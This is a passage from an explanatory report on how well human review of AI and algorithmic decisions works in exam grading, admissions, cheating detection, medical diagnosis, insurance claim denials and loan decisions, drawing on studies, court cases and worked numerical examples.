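The algorithm lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Without it, the share of A and A* grades would have been 10 percentage points higher. Critics said that it punished poorer students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that the reductions were similar across social groups overall, though better-off students lost more at the top grades and poorer students lost more at lower grades. Similar reductions can still be unfair if some schools had inflated their estimates more than others.

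The grades lasted only a few days. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* says they "did not command public confidence", and students instead received the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual found that the grades teachers gave in 2020 at A level and GCSE (the exams at 16) were on average about half a grade higher than in earlier years, as summarised in TeachingTimes' *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*. Cambridge Assessment's *An analysis of grade boundary marks in A levels and GCSEs* shows that in one English Literature A level, the share of students with an A or better rose from 30.9% in 2019 to 43.3% in 2020 at schools that entered students in both years.

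This can happen even when every teacher is honest. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of an A. A teacher who predicts each student's most likely grade will give ten As, although only about six of the students would have earned one in an exam. Each prediction is reasonable, but the grades are too high overall. According to the same evaluation, teachers mostly didn't introduce new bias between groups, so the people most disadvantaged were those who had grades from a stricter year and were competing with the class of 2020.

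Because there were no exams, nobody can say whether the algorithm or the teachers misgraded more students. The algorithm was better at keeping national results steady, while teachers were better placed to recognise unusual students. Ofqual might have kept more of both advantages by letting schools present evidence for these students before results day, though checking thousands of claims in one summer would have been hard.

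### What advisers find out by asking

Georgia State University left much more room for this kind of knowledge. Its software flagged students who might be in academic trouble, and an adviser decided what to do. In a trial that began with students who entered in 2016, the university assigned 520 to specially trained advisers who used these alerts and regularly reviewed each student's degree plan. Another 517 got ordinary advising.

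After four years, the first group had earned six more credits on average and had slightly better grades. After six years, its graduation rate was 7% higher. But the trial ran at eleven institutions, and only Georgia State had significant gains. The trial also tested the whole package, so it can't show how much the advisers' judgment contributed.

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined the advisers' records. They paired students who looked almost identical in the university's data at enrollment, then swapped the advisers' recorded actions within each pair in the analysis. If the actions had no effect and reflected nothing beyond the data, the swap shouldn't change how well the actions predict the students' results.

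Five of the 20 kinds of action failed this test, including drawing up a degree plan and correcting a student's timetable. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions that advisers took, hence the estimate that about two thirds of interventions plausibly rested on context the algorithm lacked.

In one example from the advisers' notes, a student had a medical condition that made long walks impossible. The adviser found classes in buildings near each other, which no field in the university's database would have prompted.

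The two-thirds figure is better read as an upper limit for these five kinds of action, because it counts every use of them, whether or not the adviser knew anything special about that student. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that records like these can't establish expertise by themselves. For instance, students who already plan to come back next term may be the ones who ask for a timetable, which would make timetable advice look effective. Three of the five actions were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers had spotted trouble that the data missed, but we can't rule out from these numbers that the advice did harm.

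The comparison also used only what the university knew at enrolment. An adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades could therefore appear to be using private knowledge, even though software with current data would have had those grades too.

### Essays marked by software

State school tests in the United States now rely heavily on automated marking. Texas introduced it for longer written answers in December 2023. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) sets out the rules. An engine, trained on human-marked answers, first scores every English-language answer. At least a quarter then go to human markers, including answers that look unusual or fall near the border between two scores. If a person marks an answer, the person's score stands. The agency requires the engine's scores to match human markers' scores as often as human markers' scores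 match each other.

A school or parent can ask for a person to mark an answer again. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports 64,489 such requests for reading tests in spring 2026, up from 2,758 two years earlier. More than 13,300 scores went up, of which the engine had originally given 58% and people 42%.

These figures are hard to interpret, although they look bad for the engine. People mark only a minority of answers, so 42% is a disproportionately large share of the corrections, but they mark the borderline answers, where markers disagree most. Schools also choose which tests to send back.

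The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) explains that a review can't lower a score in Texas. Suppose two equally good markers disagree on 40 of 100 essays, and the second gives 20 a higher score and 20 a lower one. Under the Texas rule, the second marking produces 20 improvements and no reductions, although neither marker is better. That 20% improvement rate is close to the statewide rate in 2026. In 2025, a Texas judge ruling against districts that had sued over the scoring wrote that re-marking shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'".

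Ordinary disagreement is a much less convincing explanation for the changes in Dallas third-graders' scores that year. The district sent back about 450 of their tests, and 85% of the scores went up, many by at least 4 points out of 10.

At one Dallas high school, re-marking turned seven fails into passes, which spared some students a remedial class. But a request for re-marking costs $50 if the score doesn't change. The principal doubted that the school's mostly low-income families would risk the money, so the students depended on the district to pay.

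*11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) describes a correction that September in which about 27,200 Texas students gained credit for very short typed answers, none of which the engine had marked.

Massachusetts had a clearer software failure in 2025, when a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). People mark 10% of essays a second time as a check, but a primary school teacher reported the problem after noticing that scores didn't fit her students' essays. One essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official thought it deserved 6. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, the check would have covered about 140 of them among 75,000 essays, where they could easily be mistaken for normal disagreement. The teacher knew what her students could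 do, and the results were still preliminary, so there was time to fix them.

Texas's education agency estimates that marking everything by hand would cost the state an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. General-purpose language models may be a cheap alternative for universities, but a study described in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) found that they marked too generously to give a reliable picture of performance.

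### A second reader for admissions essays

Admissions offices across the United States are turning to similar tools to help with applications, according to Bloomberg's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). The University of North Carolina says that AI gives its staff "data points" about essays and transcripts, while trained people evaluate every application (Fortune, 2025).

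Virginia Tech used to have two people score each admissions essay on a 12-point scale, and a third stepped in if they differed by more than four points. Under the new process, described in the university's *FAQs* (2025), people make all admissions decisions, but an AI model replaces one of the two essay scorers. A second person reads the essay if the model and the first person differ by more than two points.

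If the reader gives an essay 5 and the model gives it 8, another person now looks at it. Under the old rule, a 5 and an 8 from two readers would have stood. So the model can prompt more human reviews, but it can't lower anybody's score by itself. However, an essay that the reader and the model both score too low gets one human reading instead of two. This is a real risk if the model has learned the preferences of past readers. The check is also much weaker if readers see the model's score before choosing their own, because of automation bias.

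### When staff accept a cheating flag

Teachers also use software to detect essays that AI has written. Suppose 1,000 students hand in essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 80 of those and flags 2% of the 900 honest essays will flag 98 in total, 18 of them wrongly. A reviewer then has to find those 18, and the text of an essay may not show who wrote it.

Staff at Adelphi University in New York seem to have made little effort to check an AI detector's result. A history professor accused a first-year student, Orion Newby, of submitting an AI-generated essay after Turnitin's detection software gave it a score of 100%. The violation report didn't explain how the software had reached that figure, according to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*. Newby said his only help had come from a tutor in the university's programme for autistic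 students. The university found against him and rejected his appeal.

Newby sued, and in January 2026 a judge ordered the university to clear his record. The judge called the finding and the rejected appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", Newsday reports. Newby had submitted results from other detection software that contradicted Turnitin's, but the university never properly addressed them. LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* reports that the professor had indicated in an email that he expected the academic integrity office to evaluate the case independently.

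Several people made decisions in this process, but none of them properly reviewed the flag. The professor could treat it as provisional because an office would investigate, and the office could treat the accusation as the professor's considered view. The case shows that staff punished a student over a flag they hadn't adequately checked. It doesn't prove who wrote the essay, because the court ruled on how the university had handled the evidence.

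Australian Catholic University had a rule against relying on Turnitin's AI detector alone. NDTV reported that the university recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, though the university called those figures substantially overstated. According to RNZ (2025), the university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any that rested only on the detector. Investigators did overrule accusations, but students reportedly had to prove their innocence, often with little time to respond.

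## What does human review change in healthcare?

A radiologist who sees an AI's reading of an X-ray and a doctor who signs an insurer's refusal to pay do very different kinds of review. The radiologist wants to know what is wrong with the patient and has good reason to fear missing something. The insurer's doctor decides whether the company should pay, usually without meeting the patient, and works for an employer that saves money on each refusal.

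### Radiologists with a better adviser

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so the task was close to their normal job. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimate of how likely each condition was, which was based only on the X-ray. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and lab results.

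No definitive test exists for most of these conditions, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists used the AI's predictions, moving their own estimates about 18% closer to them. They did better with the AI's help when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its predictions were uncertain. On average, these effects cancelled out.

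To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the two opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

new log-odds = b × (the AI's evidence) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds)

Someone who combined them perfectly would have b = d = 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight. They also treated its evidence as entirely new, although they had looked at the same X-ray. An invented case shows how the second mistake does harm:

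1. One patient in ten has the condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts this patient's chance at 30%.
2. The AI also says 30%, because of the same shadow. It has added nothing, so the radiologist should stay at 30%.
3. Taken alone, a rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9. With the weights above, the radiologist moves to about 40%.
4. The radiologists typically treated a missed condition as twice as bad as a false alarm, which makes follow-up worthwhile above 33%. The patient now gets a follow-up that the evidence doesn't support.

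Giving the AI more weight would help when it is confident, but could make things worse when it is repeating what the radiologist has already seen. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggests that developers could instead train an AI to focus on information that radiologists aren't already using, even if it then performs less well by itself.

The algorithm dates from 2019, and a newer one might beat more of the radiologists. Results also varied a lot around the average, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help.

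### Deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 that tested how doctors handle wrong advice from a language model. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. Some doctors got error-free suggestions, while others got suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious mistakes.

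The planted mistakes affected three of the six cases. A newsletter by Patel gives average scores of 73.3% for the doctors who received the bad advice and 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases where it appeared.

Patel attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to the AI. The trial measured how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice, and it had no group working without AI advice. Advice that is wrong in half of all cases is also far worse than most hospitals would tolerate. The trial shows that 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the model weren't enough to protect these doctors from bad advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor received it.

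Experience seems to help reviewers somewhat in catching an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of cases right when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got about 20% right and the most experienced about 46%.

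These results are compatible with the chest X-ray experiment, where radiologists gave the AI too little weight, because a doctor can undervalue an AI's generally good advice overall and still follow it in some cases where it is wrong. The chest X-ray experiment estimated how radiologists treated the advice across all cases, while the other two measured what happened when the advice was wrong. The form of the advice may matter too, since a radiologist can't tell from a single suggested category how sure the AI is.

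### Letting AI sort and people read

Breast screening can use AI without requiring a radiologist to dispute its output on every image. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, which ran within the national screening programme, used AI to decide how many readers each one needed. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the image. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with scores of 10.

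Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI cut reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. If about a tenth of women score 10 and their mammograms are read twice, while the rest are read once, a hundred mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, which is close to the reported cut.

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results for about 106,000 women, whom the researchers had randomly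 assigned to one process or the other:

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Headlines reported that AI had cut these cancers by 12%, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the AI process was at least not much worse than the process without AI, and it met that standard.

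The better detection rate is less likely to be due to chance. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm.

MASAI is good evidence for spending less human time on low-risk cases, but not for full automation, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and people decided whom to call back. It also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's sorting of cases and how much from its marks on the images.

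### AI alone against doctors

In the chest X-ray experiment, AI beat most radiologists at a narrow task. Microsoft has tested AI on the broader task of diagnosing a patient from the beginning. Its system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) compares them to a panel of doctors discussing a case.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early account of the project, describes the test. The AI or doctor starts with limited information and has to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The simulation keeps a running estimate of what the tests would cost, so ordering every test counts against the AI or doctor.

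EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports on a study of Microsoft's system published in *Science* in October 2026. The system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist doctors did so in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

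The doctors worked alone, whereas a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist, so the 36% is a poor guide to how a whole hospital would do. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the AI still did much better than the doctors on those.

Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that OpenAI's o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early cases, compared with about 55% and 50% for two experienced doctors. Gustavo Carneiro points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion on paper, and that nobody had to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

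Some evidence suggests that models were weaker at earlier steps in diagnosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses, Mass General Brigham study finds* describes tests of 21 models during 2025. All of them got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at listing the other conditions a doctor should consider, and that list guides which tests to order. However, the models are now out of date, and Microsoft's system had to choose its own tests.

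If AI is this much better at diagnosis, a generalist who overrides it will often be wrong. Out of 1,000 cases like the very hard ones, the system would get 170 wrong. If a doctor reviewed all 1,000 and corrected 30% of the errors, 51 more cases would be right. But review would do more harm than good if the doctor also changed more than 51 of the 830 right answers, about 6%, to wrong ones. A doctor who would solve only 36% of the cases alone may find it difficult to stay under that limit.

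But a written case leaves out much of what doctors do:

- *Examination.* A simulation can report that a patient's abdomen is tender because somebody has already pressed it and written that down. A real doctor has to notice that the patient winces, or that the patient's account doesn't fit the injury.
- *Consent.* A simulated patient never refuses a biopsy. A real one might prefer to live with some uncertainty, and a doctor has to explain the risks and respect the answer.
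- *Follow-up.* The case ends with a diagnosis, but a patient may not take the tablets, or may come back in a week with a new symptom that rules the diagnosis out.

Cases in medical journals also end in a diagnosis, usually an interesting one, so they can't show how often an AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in someone with a cold. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will talk to the system and doctors will assess them independently. This should settle some of these doubts, though EconoTimes gives no start date.

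These gaps are reasons to have somebody examine the patient, talk through the options and check that the AI has the right facts, but none of them shows that a doctor should make the final diagnosis. A doctor who did those three things could add a lot without being better than the AI at diagnosis.

### What happens to doctors' skills

Doctors need to keep their own skills to check an AI's work, and using the AI may weaken those skills. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen as the camera moves.

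In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that introduced AI in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

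A fall of six percentage points means that doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. If lost skill caused it, three months is alarmingly quick. However, the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed. It counted 795 colonoscopies before AI and 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it earlier. Since AI usually raises detection, this suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors were more rushed. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but couldn't rule out these explanations.

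The result points to a risk without reliably measuring its size, but the mechanism is plausible. A doctor who waits for the AI to draw a box on the screen gets less practice at searching the rest of the picture. That does little harm while the AI is right, but when it misses an adenoma, no box appears and the patient depends on the search skill the doctor has been using less. Bainbridge expected the same loss of skill in plant operators who no longer ran the machinery by hand.

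In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) worries that specialists who examine bone marrow samples for signs of blood cancer might also lose their skills, but offers no data on how quickly.

The share of errors a reviewer catches may fall over time. If it does, a hospital that tested its doctors in the first month would overestimate what they contribute in the third year. The hospital could protect their skills by having them do some procedures without the AI, but those patients would lose its help. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would avoid that problem, though it would take up working time.

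### When an insurer's doctor signs the refusal

Doctors in all of these studies had at least looked at the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes a system at Cigna, a large American health insurer, that didn't require this. Software called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna considered the treatment acceptable. If it wasn't, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for refusal. Doctors could sign these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

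Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and applies only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. A patient could still receive an unexpected bill.

The doctors were humans in the loop in the strict sense, but in practice they added very little beyond a signature. Under the classification by Chiodo and colleagues, signing a refusal counts as an endpoint action because the doctor could have withheld approval.

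These doctors were working as Cigna had arranged, whereas a radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion has failed at the job. Automation bias is therefore not the main explanation. Cigna also had little reason to expect many patients to appeal. When it considered adding one test to the system, it expected about 5% of them to do so.

Pressure can also come from targets. UnitedHealth, another insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the predicted length. Staff could depart from the prediction for an individual, but not often if they wanted to meet the target. UnitedHealth said the program was only a guide and didn't make coverage decisions.

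Patients have sued both companies. In the complaint against UnitedHealth, they allege that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. That figure can't be treated as the program's error rate, though it often is, because very few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than average. Appeals alone can't show whether the true error rate is much lower or too high to defend.

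In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The company had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case against Cigna to proceed. Neither judge decided whether the refusals were wrong, but the rulings suggest that an insurer that promises a doctor's decision may have to show that a doctor made it.

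### Rules that reserve refusals for clinicians

American regulators have mostly responded by letting software approve care but letting only clinicians refuse it. In February 2024, the federal agency that oversees Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance within the public programme for older people, told insurers they could use algorithms but had to base each decision on the patient's own circumstances. A suitable health professional must review any refusal made on medical grounds.

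Several states have gone further:

- *California*, since January 2025, has let only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. AI can't refuse, delay or change it on those grounds.
- *Texas*, since September 2025, has barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part.
- *Arizona*, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

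Requiring human review only for refusals makes sense because a patient may go without a scan that software wrongly refuses, whereas a wrong approval loses the insurer some money. It also gives insurers a reason to automate approvals, which patients want anyway.

A rule that only requires a doctor's signature wouldn't have changed much at Cigna, because the doctors were already signing. Arizona's wording fits the problem better, but a regulator would need evidence of how the doctor reached the decision. Records of how long each file was open would show if doctors were spending 1.2 seconds on each one, but not whether a doctor who kept a file open longer paid attention to it.

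State rules also have a large gap. Many American employers pay their workers' medical costs directly and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules, and they cover well over half of workers with job-based insurance.

Human reviewers may also work for companies that gain from refusals. In January 2026 the federal government began a trial called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should pay for certain procedures. Only a licensed clinician can recommend refusing payment, but the companies receive a share of the money saved by preventing treatment they judge wasteful. A patient would probably be safer with software run by someone who gains nothing from refusals than with a hurried doctor whose employer profits from them. Audits and penalties for wrong refusals can counter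 this incentive, but requiring a licensed clinician doesn't remove it by itself.

### Care with no clinician on the case

A few systems now work without a clinician. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy, a kind of eye damage that can lead to blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, and no doctor has to interpret the pictures.

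Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software, tested it with colleagues at ten clinics in a trial published in 2018. It caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. If 240 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, roughly the proportion in the trial, the software would miss 31 of them and wrongly refer about 71 of the others.

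If the software refers a patient by mistake, the patient makes an unnecessary visit to a specialist, who can correct the error. A missed case is worse, because the patient goes home reassured. But many people with diabetes never have their eyes tested. In a trial by Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024), every young person offered the AI test during a normal diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an eye exam within six months. Requiring a human reading would have protected some patients from the software's errors, but it would have left many others with no exam.

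The company accepts liability for the software's mistakes when clinics use it as intended, and carries insurance to cover those mistakes. The American Medical Association also thinks developers of autonomous systems should bear this liability. Matthias worried about this kind of software, meant for places with no expert, but here the company agreed beforehand to pay for the software's errors. The clinic still has to take usable pictures and make sure patients get their referrals.

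In January 2026 Utah announced a riskier approach, a pilot that lets AI from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. A patient pays $4 and answers questions, and the AI either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, ADHD drugs and injections. The pilot runs under a state scheme that relaxes some rules for companies testing AI. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI, so an injured patient has somebody to claim against even though no doctor signed the renewal.

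Doctors check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles renewals in that class on its own. Doctronic has said that its AI chose the same treatment as doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases involved new complaints, though, so they don't show how well the AI decides whether to continue an existing prescription.

Agreement with doctors would be weak evidence even for renewals. If doctors refuse 3 renewals in 100, a program that approves every request will agree with them 97% of the time and miss every patient who should have stopped. If the AI makes a serious mistake once in 500 renewals, there is also about a 61% chance that the first 250 cases will contain none. Doctors would have to keep checking a sample after the AI starts working alone, paying extra attention to patients who have recently changed drugs or developed kidney problems.

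## When do a person and an AI together decide better than either alone?

A bank that gives its loan officers an AI model can check whether they decide better with it than without it. It can also check whether the officers and the model together decide better than either would alone, which is called *complementarity*. In many pairs, the AI improves the person's decisions, but the pair doesn't achieve complementarity.

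In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55% right alone and 69% with an AI's help, while the AI alone got 73%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but together they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone, so a company selling the AI and someone arguing for full automation could both truthfully cite the result in their favor.

### What happens on average

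*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and mid-2023, including the one on hotel reviews. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and the full set gave 370 comparisons. To put these on one scale, the researchers divided each difference in average performance by the typical spread of individual scores, and called the result *g*.

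Pairs scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. On a test where individual scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3. So AI usually helped people, but using only the stronger of the two would have worked better still. The researchers could see from the results which was stronger, but an organisation has to find that out for itself.

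Results varied widely around the average. When the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. When people were better alone, the pair did better than people alone by 0.46. The hotel-review researchers also had people identify birds, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People got 81% right alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. That would fit Bainbridge's point that companies ask factory operators to check a computer they can't outperform.

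Pairs also did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), as most decisions in hiring, lending and diagnosis require. They did slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference to how well pairs did.

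These figures describe average performance. A doctor who slightly lowers accuracy but prevents a few disasters may still be worth having, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge.

### What stronger models change

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an October 2026 update by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked small samples. Across 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, person-AI pairs did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone. In those, pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the most unusual experiments were excluded.

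The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that pairs are getting worse, because the tasks differ and the margins of error overlap. But more capable tools haven't closed the gap. If pairs still tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is stronger than the person, better models will make complementarity harder to achieve, because the AI will be stronger more often. Peer-reviewed experiments take time to appear, so most of them tested weaker models than organisations can buy now.

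A weaker party can still improve on a stronger one, but only if it has information the other lacks or does a part of the job that the other does badly. In the update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and few of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had divided tasks this way.

### Learning when to trust the AI

People in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out the right answers. Only ten studies gave some participants *outcome feedback*, the correct answer after each case.

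With feedback, pairs did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This makes sense, because feedback lets people learn which explanations to distrust. But only 24 comparisons had both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

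Feedback also has to arrive in time to be useful. A radiologist may see a biopsy result within weeks, but a loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. The bank could have officers practise on old loans, deciding each one and then seeing the outcome. This practice would take some working hours, and the lessons could go out of date if new loans differ from the old ones.

### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

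Even a person and an AI who both know their own limits perfectly can do worse together than either alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved this under three assumptions:

- Each party estimates a probability, and the estimates are *calibrated*. Among applicants to whom the officer gives a 60% chance of repaying, 60% repay.
- The decision is yes or no, and both kinds of error count equally.
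- A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a decision, without using anything else. The bank might average them, or follow whichever party is more confident.

Under the theorem, a rule that always does at least as well as the less accurate party, whatever the applicants are like, must follow the same party every time, except where the other is completely certain. A rule that combines two uncertain opinions will therefore do worse than both parties in some situations.

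An invented group of 340 applicants shows how this can happen:

| Applicants | What they would do | Officer's estimate of repayment | Model's estimate of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Repay | 60% | 20% |
| 30 | Repay | 20% | 60% |
| 20 | Default | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | Default | 0% | 60% |
| 120 | Default | 0% | 20% |
| 120 | Default | 20% | 0% |

The officer and the model are both calibrated. The officer gives 50 people a 60% chance of repaying, and 30 of them repay. The officer gives another 150 people a 20% chance, and 30 of them repay too. Working alone and approving anyone above 50%, the officer approves 20 people who default and refuses 30 who would have repaid, which makes 50 errors. The model also makes 50 errors when working alone.

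If the bank follows whichever estimate is further from 50%, it uses the 20% estimate for everyone in the top two rows, so it refuses all 60 good applicants. It gets the rest right, but its 60 errors are more than either party made alone. Averaging the estimates gives the same result.

The same table shows two ways to avoid this problem. One is to let a party decide the cases it is certain about. If the officer decides every case except those where the model gives a 0% chance, errors fall from 50 to 30. The party must be completely certain, because even a 95% estimate can be badly wrong in the cases where the other party disagrees. Lenders can rarely be certain about repayment, but an officer who has the tax return can be nearly certain that the model used a mistyped income.

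The other solution is to record both parties' estimates together with the outcomes. The bank would then find that applicants with one estimate of 60% and one of 20% always repay, which it could not have learned from either party's track record alone. It could approve exactly those applicants and make no errors.

Combining opinions also works when the errors in them are independent, which is why a majority of jurors can be more accurate than any one juror. A bank officer and a model that use the same file can easily make the same mistake, so the bank can't count on their errors being independent.

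The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the bird experiment shows that a particular pair can still do very well. The theorem also may not extend to decisions with more than two options, such as a diagnosis. An AI can offer a short list of possible answers in these cases, and *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites research in which lists improved people's accuracy more than single answers did.

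### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A bank can avoid combining opinions by giving each case to one party. The decorator's bank already does this when it refers scores between 5% and 12% to an officer. Suppose its model makes 400 errors in 10,000 cases, spread like this:

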